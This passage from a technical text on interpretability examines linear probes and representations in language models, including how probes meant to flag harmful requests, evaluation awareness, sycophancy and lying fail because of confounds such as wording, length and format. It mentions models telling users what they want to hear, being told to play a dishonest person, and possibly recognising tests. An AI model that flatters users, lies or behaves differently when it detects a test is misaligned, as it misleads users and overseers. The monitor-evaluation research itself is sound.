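Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for multi-dimensional representations by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, they found three groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

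Something that needs two dimensions may still be two separate one-dimensional features, as latitude and longitude can be. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For the days, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation. On a score combining both criteria, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The score is useful for finding candidates, but several groups that nobody has interpreted scored higher.

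Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To test whether the circle affected the answers, they moved the embedding of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 right, about as many as expected from guessing.

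The circle formed by the embeddings of the days of the week shows which days are neighbours, but it isn't a continuous scale of time. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Mistral's embedding towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 times of day. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart, and "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's embedding around the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the embeddings formed seven clusters with mostly empty space between them.

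This makes it harder to say whether the days of the week refute the idea that features are one-dimensional. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curved structures can arise from one-dimensional features that tend to be active together, and reconstructs several such structures from small sets of sparse-autoencoder features. These examples are weak evidence because the sets were chosen by inspection. But if the embeddings occupy only seven points, one feature per day can describe them as accurately as a circle can. The circle is still the simpler description of a model that adds days by rotation.

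In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a structure with more dimensions. They tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, using prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. A linear map from the top eight principal components predicted each object's position on a sphere after training on the other objects. In all but one model, R² reached 0.65–0.85 at the best layers, with median errors as low as 12–21 degrees. The embeddings showed no sign of the edge that a flat star chart would have, where neighbouring stars end up on opposite sides.

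The test was fairly easy, since Orion stays in the training data when Betelgeuse, one of its stars, is left out. The sphere was also weaker when the prompts were about other topics, such as an object's age or temperature. The sphere's role is unclear, because the models can state celestial coordinates much more precisely than it encodes them.

### Values stored at different sizes

A circle still lies in a plane that a linear map can read. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where no such plane exists. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores it in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position by the size of its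 representation.

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, a two-letter sequence can be stored as the first letter plus a tenth of the second. Then bb is 0, ba is 0.1, ab is 1 and aa is 1.1. A threshold of 0.5 gives the first letter, but no single threshold gives the second, because it alternates between b and a as the number grows. Once we know the first letter, we can subtract its value and read the second from what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each layer has to come off before the next is readable.

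The test of how each network stored its tokens was to try replacing tokens in the stored vector and check whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. All the networks solved the original task at least 95% of the time.

| Assumed form of storage | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
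| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear methods succeeded on a small network trained to output the sequence without seeing its own previous outputs, so small size alone doesn't explain their failure on the other small networks. The onion method also worked on the large networks, which do have separate directions, so its success alone doesn't rule out a linear representation. These results refute the strong claim that all features are directions in every neural network. But the task was artificial, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether language models store anything the way these small networks do.

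### Black and white, or mine and yours

A representation can also look non-linear only because the researcher chose an unsuitable label. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study of OthelloGPT, small neural networks predicted the board from the embeddings much better than linear probes did, so the board seemed to be stored non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the relabelling described earlier, from black and white to mine and yours.

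| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Neural network: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

We can see why by writing c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and p = 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m = c × p is 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the model stores m and p along two directions, their four combinations form the corners of a square. Adjacent corners have different colours, so no straight line can separate black from white. A neural network can recover the colour by multiplying m by p.

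The 75% is less impressive than it looks. On average over a full game, about 54% of the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

Steering confirmed that the new labels matched something the model uses. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors per position relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same probe accuracies.

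Nanda and colleagues also imagine a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity. Researchers could make any decodable property look linear if they were free to redefine it, so the new definition should be simple, and they should test it on new data or with an intervention, as Nanda and colleagues did.

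### Testing for a line

**Linear and flexible probes.** If a small neural network predicts a concept much better than a linear probe does, the concept is present but not fully linear under that label. Flexible probes also memorize more, so both probes need the same training data and control task, and each needs its own tuned penalty. For black and white discs, the neural network beat the linear probe by about 24 percentage points. A gap near zero is harder to interpret. Linear probes and ordinary neural networks both failed on the onion representations, although a probe that removed one token at a time was right 98% of the time. Both kinds of probe would succeed for "Wednesday" on the circle, so this comparison can't show how many directions are needed to represent the days.

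A researcher can count the directions a concept uses by averaging the embeddings for each value of the concept and computing the principal components of the averages. Averages that lie on a line vary along one component. If the averages for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, they vary equally along two components. If they are equally long vectors at right angles to each other, they vary equally along six. Noise adds small components, so only those that improve predictions on held-out data should count.

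Another sign of curvature, described in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), is that probe directions rotate as the value changes. On the circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are 51 degrees apart, while on a line they would be parallel. Noise alone can produce larger angles, so the comparison needs split-half cosines for each step.

A concept with degrees, such as temperature, can lie on a line without being evenly spaced. If the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9, a linear probe gets an R² of 0.92 even though the position is the square of the value. Plotting the average position of each value on held-out data would show the uneven spacing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that many features keep their order along a direction over a useful range, which is a weaker property than even spacing.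 Even steps in an embedding may also have uneven effects on the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer embedding around the weekday circle at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

**Additivity.** If two attributes each contribute their own vector, changing one should shift the embedding by the same amount whatever the value of the other. For attributes with values a or a′ and b or b′, this means

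$$h(a,b)-h(a',b)-h(a,b')+h(a',b')=0 .$$

The earlier French and English texts about women and men pass this test, since (3, 2) − (1, 2) − (−1, −2) + (−3, −2) = (0, 0). In the Othello example, disc colour and player to move fail it when represented by the number m, because 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4. The attributes "mine" and "player to move" pass because they have separate directions.

### Two statistical tests and their null hypotheses

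In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested additivity on 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre". They averaged the embeddings for each of 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each concept to the remaining averages, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. For the null distribution, they shuffled the pairing of concepts and embeddings 100 times. The hit rate is how often the correct combination was among the five closest to the prediction.

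| Model | Cosine with true average | Same, shuffled | Hit rate | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

All the differences were significant at p < 0.01. LLaMA-2 has the highest cosine but the smallest advantage over shuffling, so the cosines need to be compared with the shuffled scores. In an untrained BERT, the cosine was 0.988 with both real and shuffled concepts. Its hit rate was still 44%, the same as after a million training steps, so a model can have a high hit rate without having learned anything.

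Lee and colleagues object that rejecting such a null hypothesis does not establish a linear representation. They are right, because shuffling removes every connection between concepts and embeddings, not just the additive one. Embeddings with large interactions between concepts would also score better than the shuffled versions, as long as part of their structure was additive. It would be more direct to test whether adding interaction terms improves predictions for new sentences, or to split the sentences for one combination of concepts in half, average each half, and compare the cosine between the two averages with the cosine of 0.78.

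Lee and colleagues also object that the tests depend on assumptions about how the data arose and may not generalize beyond the dataset. The assumptions seem less of a problem for Guo and colleagues, since a permutation test mainly requires that the combinations be exchangeable. They matter more for *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024), which proves that an ideally trained classifier recovers the hidden factors behind its data up to a linear map, if each class forms a round cluster of a particular kind on a sphere.

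To test whether this holds for real images, they used attributes that people had assigned to photographs, such as whether the object looks darker or larger than usual. They fitted linear classifiers to the second-to-last layer of two image models, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. After a Bonferroni correction for 85 tests, the classifiers decoded most attributes significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. Linear classifiers could also decode some attributes, including "darker" and "brighter", from the raw pixels or an untrained network.

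Here too, a mostly non-linear attribute could still pass with an accuracy of 55%. The p-values are probably also too low, because they come from ten overlapping samples of the same images. In a separate experiment with artificial images, Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic factors such as orientation, which they thought might lie on a curve, so the experiment could not detect the most likely exceptions to linearity.

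## Does the probe read the concept or something correlated with it?

Suppose most of our French texts are about men and most of our English texts are about women. A probe trained to recognize French can then score well by detecting gender. Testing on held-out texts from the same collection won't reveal this, because language and gender are correlated there too. Shuffling the labels won't either, since it breaks their connection to both language and gender. Grouped splits only stop the probe from recognizing individual names or templates. To find out what the probe relies on, we have to test it on texts where language and gender aren't correlated.

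### A probe for French that detects men

Take 1,000 texts, half of them French. 90% of the French texts are about men, and 90% of the English ones are about women. At some layer, the first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for French and −1 for English, but it has the wrong sign in a random 20% of texts. The second coordinate is always 1 for men and −1 for women. If we label French +1 and English −1, the label's correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with the language coordinate and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the gender coordinate. The correlation between the two coordinates is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Least squares gives the weights

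$$w=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.48\\0.48&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.28\\0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

When the two coordinates point to different languages, the gender coordinate determines the output because its weight is larger, so the probe classifies every text about a man as French. The table compares this probe with a second one, which was trained on texts where language and gender are unrelated and has weights (0.6, 0).

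| Share of French texts about men, and of English texts about women | Accuracy, trained on the skewed texts | Accuracy, trained on balanced texts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The balanced probe is less accurate on the skewed collection, so anyone who chose between the two probes by held-out accuracy would pick the one that detects men.

The same thing can happen even when the language coordinate is always right. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may put weight on a correlated feature even if the concept's own features classify every text correctly. The proof applies to the probe with the widest gap between the classes, to which unpenalized logistic regression converges. Suppose the French men are at (1, 2), the French women at (5, −2), the English women at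 (−1, −2) and the English men at (−5, 2). The language coordinate alone separates the languages, but some texts are only 1 unit from the boundary. With the weights (1, 1), every text is 2.1 units away, so the probe learns these weights. It gives a text by a new French woman at (1, −2) a score of −1 and classifies it as English.

### Probes for harmful requests

Researchers have proposed probes as a low-compute way to detect harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last-token embeddings of seven chat models. The harmful examples came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used for training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests,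 and Dolly contains only harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy on the same datasets | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (wrongly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
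| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |

The figures for HarmBench and AdvBench are the shares of requests that the probe flagged at a fixed threshold, so 50% is not the chance level. A badly placed threshold could make these shares low even if the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, and a better threshold alone is unlikely to fix that.

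Differences in wording between the datasets probably explain much of the failure. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe could therefore learn to classify commands as harmless.

Further experiments support the idea that the probes rely on wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17%. The drop suggests that the probes had responded to the phrasing, although the rephrasing may also have made the requests more like Alpaca's, which are also machine-written. The probes also flagged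 40–80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary texts, and held out each dataset in turn. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. It flagged 91% of AdvBench, more than twice the share flagged by the Llama probe in the table, but only 43% of HarmBench.

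Many of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a probe could predict the label by recognizing the dataset. A probe could identify the dataset from the embeddings 89% of the time. But the gap was also large for datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it.

### Why every probe needs a text-only baseline

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with Naive Bayes, a classifier with no access to the language model. It counts how often each word or short word sequence occurs in the harmful and harmless training texts, and combines these frequencies as if they were independent. Its accuracy on held-out texts from the training datasets was 84–100%, and usually above 95%. A probe's 99.6% accuracy on the same kind of text is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm. The comparison doesn't show that the probes used the same words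 as Naive Bayes. It also doesn't show that Naive Bayes would have failed in the same way on new datasets, because Wang and colleagues didn't test it on them.

Chance level and shuffled labels can make a probe's score look far more impressive than it is. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
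| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier on word counts | 54.6% |
| Best probe | 63.6% |

The probe scores 53 points higher than a probe trained on shuffled labels, but only 9 points higher than a classifier trained on word counts. The 9-point difference is the relevant measure of what the model's layers add.

How much a probe improves on a text-only baseline also depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), counts of words and word pairs alone reached an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity, since toxic texts often contain toxic words. For sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe, because they handle sarcasm and many negations badly.

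*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports each probe's lead over its strongest baseline. Using several baselines makes it less likely that a probe looks good only because its baseline is weak. *Represented but misread* (2026) used four baselines: word sequences, character sequences, 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average of the token embeddings before the first layer. Each baseline needs the same training texts and splits as the probe.

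A probe's lead over the baseline does not measure how well the probe detects the concept. If texts about women mention nurses, midwives and ballerinas, a probe may learn "stereotypically female job" from a few examples and recognize other such jobs that were not in the word-count baseline's training data. It would then beat the baseline by detecting the confounder better. A probe that only matches the baseline may still detect the concept, if the words identify it just as well. And as Braun's simulations showed, a text classifier with too many features learns poorly, which inflates the probe's lead.

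### Length, format, position and earlier output

Labels can also leak through features other than vocabulary, such as length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that supposedly detect whether Llama 3.1 8B represents a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so a probe could predict the label from length alone. To control for length, Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of requests from each.

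Format was harder to control because benchmark questions are often multiple-choice. Devbunova had another model rewrite users' requests in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Should be | Usual training | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
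| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | not a test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | not a test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently detects the format. It is less clear what the probe trained on all four kinds detects. All of its non-test prompts, and none of its test prompts, came from one collection of user requests, so it may have learned to recognize that source. An opening line from a dialogue also gives a model little sign that it is being tested. Devbunova partly acknowledges this by calling these prompts a proxy.

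Answer tokens can leak into the data while researchers prepare it. Some of the rewritten requests contained an "Answer:" field that the rewriting model had filled in. The usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when they included these fields, and 94–95% without them. This leak hid part of the problem, but leaks more often inflate a score. If half the texts in a truth dataset end in "Correct" and half in "Incorrect", a probe on the last token can score well just by recognizing the word.

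When one text contributes many embeddings, their position in the text can be a confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took embeddings from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each embedding by whether the model then answered correctly. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, an average of 17% of the embeddings led to a correct answer, and probes predicted the label with an average AUROC of 0.84 on held-out questions.

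Later embeddings might succeed more often because the reasoning is nearly finished. If 4% succeeded in the first half of the reasoning and 30% in the second, a probe that could only distinguish the halves would have an AUROC of 0.73. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the labels only among embeddings at the same position. Position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so a probe that detects only position should do equally well on both.

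A probe can also pick up information from the model's own earlier output. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes detected when a chat model was telling users what they wanted to hear. A classifier that used only the words of the replies had an AUROC of 0.84–0.97, and the probes added only 0.01–0.08. When a probe is used to look for a hidden intention in the embeddings, most of what it detects may therefore already be visible in the reply.

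The comparison with a text baseline is fair only if the baseline is given all the text the model has processed by that point. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that before the model reasoned, probes for its decision to intervene only slightly outperformed a classifier given just the prompt, but that after it reasoned, they clearly outperformed the same classifier. The paper concludes that the reasoning adds information about the decision. That is plausible, but the reasoning may have stated the decision outright, and the classifier was not given that text.

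### Four remedies

For the French probe, a counterfactual pair could be an English text and its French translation. Such pairs balance gender, topic, tone and anything else that translation preserves, including confounders nobody has thought of. The probe can still use other properties that translation changes, such as length if the French versions are always longer.

Goel and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their pairs of correct and incorrect arithmetic, which still differed in digits, units and length. At the last token, their probes' AUROC was exactly 0.5 before the first layer and rose by 0.38–0.41 after it, which they took as evidence that the model computes the signal. But a single layer is unlikely to check arithmetic, so much of that rise may come from surface differences that the layer copied to the last token. Their test on unseen types of error is better evidence.

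When pairs are unavailable, a researcher can balance or reweight the data. The skewed collection has 450 texts about men and 50 about women in French, and the reverse in English. Giving the 100 texts in the rare combinations nine times the weight makes language and gender uncorrelated, and the probe's weights become (0.6, 0). Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 1,000 weighted texts give only about as much precision as 1,800²/9,000 = 360 equally weighted ones.

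Reweighting can't help if a combination is missing altogether. It also has little effect when there are more dimensions than texts and the penalty is small, because the probe then fits every training label almost exactly and there are hardly any errors left to reweight. Fomin tried seven remedies, including three kinds of reweighting and class balancing, and the best improved results on unseen datasets by 0.7 points.

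Residualising subtracts the part of each embedding that a linear regression can predict from the known confounders. In the French example, this sets the gender coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.48 times the gender from the language coordinate. The language coordinate keeps its sign, so a new probe is 80% accurate for any mix of men and women. Residualising doesn't remove the effects of unmeasured confounders, or nonlinear effects such as a jump in the embedding once a text exceeds a certain length.

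Residualising also fails if the confounder and the concept always go together. If all the French texts were about men and all the English ones about women, residualising would subtract 0.6 times the gender. Both languages would then have the same average embedding, and a ridge probe would have zero weights even though the language coordinate is still right 80% of the time.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (inferring the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type 100% of the time. After they residualised on the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

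They concluded that the probe had detected only the format. But each reasoning type came from one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. They acknowledge that the method may have removed real signal and suggest residualising only on length and the number of options. Their data show that when each class has its own source, a perfect score is not evidence that the probe reads the concept.

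A test set in which the concept and the confounder disagree can reveal that a probe relies on the confounder, though it doesn't improve the probe. XSTest, for example, contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so the word "kill" alone no longer predicts the label. Such a test covers only the confounders its designers anticipated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt excluded from training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the lead was 0.03–0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

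### When a probe transfers and when it does not

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after a model has been trained further. He fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on the prompts from other sources.

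The probes transferred even though the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only change, the fraction of class separation a probe kept would equal the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. For the models trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 0.88–0.98 of the separation. This is useful for reusing probes, but it doesn't show that they read the concept, because a confounder can transfer too. If the probe partly detects alarming language in the base model, that model's successors probably represent such language in much the same way.

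Successful transfer doesn't show that training created the representation either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which probes on an untrained network did almost as well out of distribution as probes on a trained one, when the network was wide enough.

A failed transfer shows that this particular weight vector and threshold don't work on the new data. The threshold may be the only problem, in which case the AUROC stays high. *Latent Undertow* (2026) still keeps the threshold fixed across 29 datasets, because someone who uses a probe on new kinds of text may have no labels for adjusting it. If the AUROC falls too, the model may have no representation of the concept that is shared by the old and new data, or it may have one that the training set didn't isolate. The skewed French texts are an example of the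 second case, since the language coordinate was there all along.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models can evidently recognize harm, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the probes failed. But a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, so the embeddings the probes used may not have contained the answer.

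Training a new probe on several kinds of data at once is more informative than testing whether a probe trained on one kind works on the others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, but they almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so at least one direction works for all, despite the earlier probes' poor transfer to those answers.

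One failure resembles the reversed correlation in the French example. In one dataset, the model was told to play a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. It had apparently learned to detect factual truth with the labels reversed.

The joint probe could also succeed without the model having a general representation of lying. Suppose the model has one direction for factual errors and another for flattery, and the projection onto each is near zero for the other kind of text. The sum of the two directions would then detect both. To distinguish this from a general representation, a researcher could train the probe on all kinds of lies but one and test it on the one left out. A sum of separate detectors would not help with a kind of lie that none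 of them had been trained on.

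## Does the model use the direction that the probe found?

A probe for gender can pass every test described so far even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe found. The embedding may contain the information without it affecting any output, like the number in the invented model that every unembedding vector multiplied by zero. To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher has to alter the embedding, run the rest of the model on the altered vector, and see what changes.

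### Why models carry information they don't use

In a language model such as LLaMA-2, each layer adds its result to the embedding it receives, so information from the input remains unless some layer cancels it. Training rewards good predictions, so it puts little pressure on the model to remove unused information as long as the embedding has room for it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can detect a property that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the networks saw only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on these networks' sentence vectors still distinguished past from present in new sentences 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same number of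 pairs with mixed tenses, the figure was 80–83%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63% for the networks trained on past tense and was about the same for the others. The tense labels were imperfect because an automatic parser had assigned them, and some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data.

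Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to show that a probe can find information a network doesn't need. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random place in a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" from the networks' vectors well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about the "c". The experiment shows that the networks carried this information, but it doesn't show that they learned to represent it, because an untrained network might also have passed it on.

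### Ablation and steering

Let u be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The two basic interventions replace an embedding h with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u \quad\text{(ablation)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h+\alpha u \quad\text{(steering)}.$$

Ablation sets the component along u to zero and tests whether the model's behavior depends on it. Steering adds a chosen amount α along u and tests whether that is enough to produce the expected change. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a model writes "she" only when a text is about a person and that person is female, ablating the gender direction disrupts its choice of "she", but adding that direction to the embedding of a text about a stone doesn't produce the word.

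Setting the component along u to zero can move embeddings far from those of any real text. If the component is 51 for women and 49 for men, this moves every embedding by about 50 units. Replacing the component with its average, 50, also removes the difference between women and men, but moves each embedding by only about 1 unit.

A 2026 comparison tested the mean difference and a direction from logistic regression for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at layer 12 of Llama 3. Both directions detected sycophancy on held-out data with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along either changed the behaviour steadily as α grew. But ablating the mean difference reduced sycophancy, while ablating the logistic direction had no detectable effect. Someone who ablated only the logistic direction might have concluded that the model doesn't use a linear representation of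 sycophancy at that layer.

A likely reason is that a classifier's weights are a filter, and ablating a filter can leave much of the concept in place, as with the French and English texts. Ablating u changes the difference between the class means from Δμ to Δμ − (Δμ·u)u. This multiplies the distance between the means by sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and Δμ. The best detectors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, so ablating one of them would leave 89–97% of that distance.

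### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were the first to test systematically whether a model needs the information that probes find. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's final-layer embeddings and measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position. Removing the directions that one linear classifier uses leaves some information behind, so they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left. They stopped when a new classifier was at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.

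BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before the removal. The word was visible in the input, which is why this figure is so high.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
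| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The last two rows are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't need. Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, but removing this information from the final layer didn't harm word prediction. Removing it from a middle layer did some damage when the word itself was hidden from BERT.

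The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them destroys almost all the information in the embeddings.

For part of speech, the kinds of errors are better evidence than the drop in accuracy. With the word hidden, removing the 12 classes lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT began to predict "rotate" instead of "and". In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200. We would expect these errors if BERT uses part of speech to decide when a function word comes next.

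### Erasing all linear information

Removing hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean embedding. This holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the logistic loss. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average output for a class depends only on that class's mean embedding, so the average output is the same for every class. For a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output, so guessing that output for every text does at least as well as the probe.

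Many linear maps make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. It whitens the embeddings, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

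where μ is the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. LEACE thus uses the filter w to measure how much of the concept an embedding contains, and subtracts that amount of the pattern Δμ. In the four texts about French and English women and men, w is (2, −2) and Δμ is (2, 0):

| Text | Embedding | After ablating Δμ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
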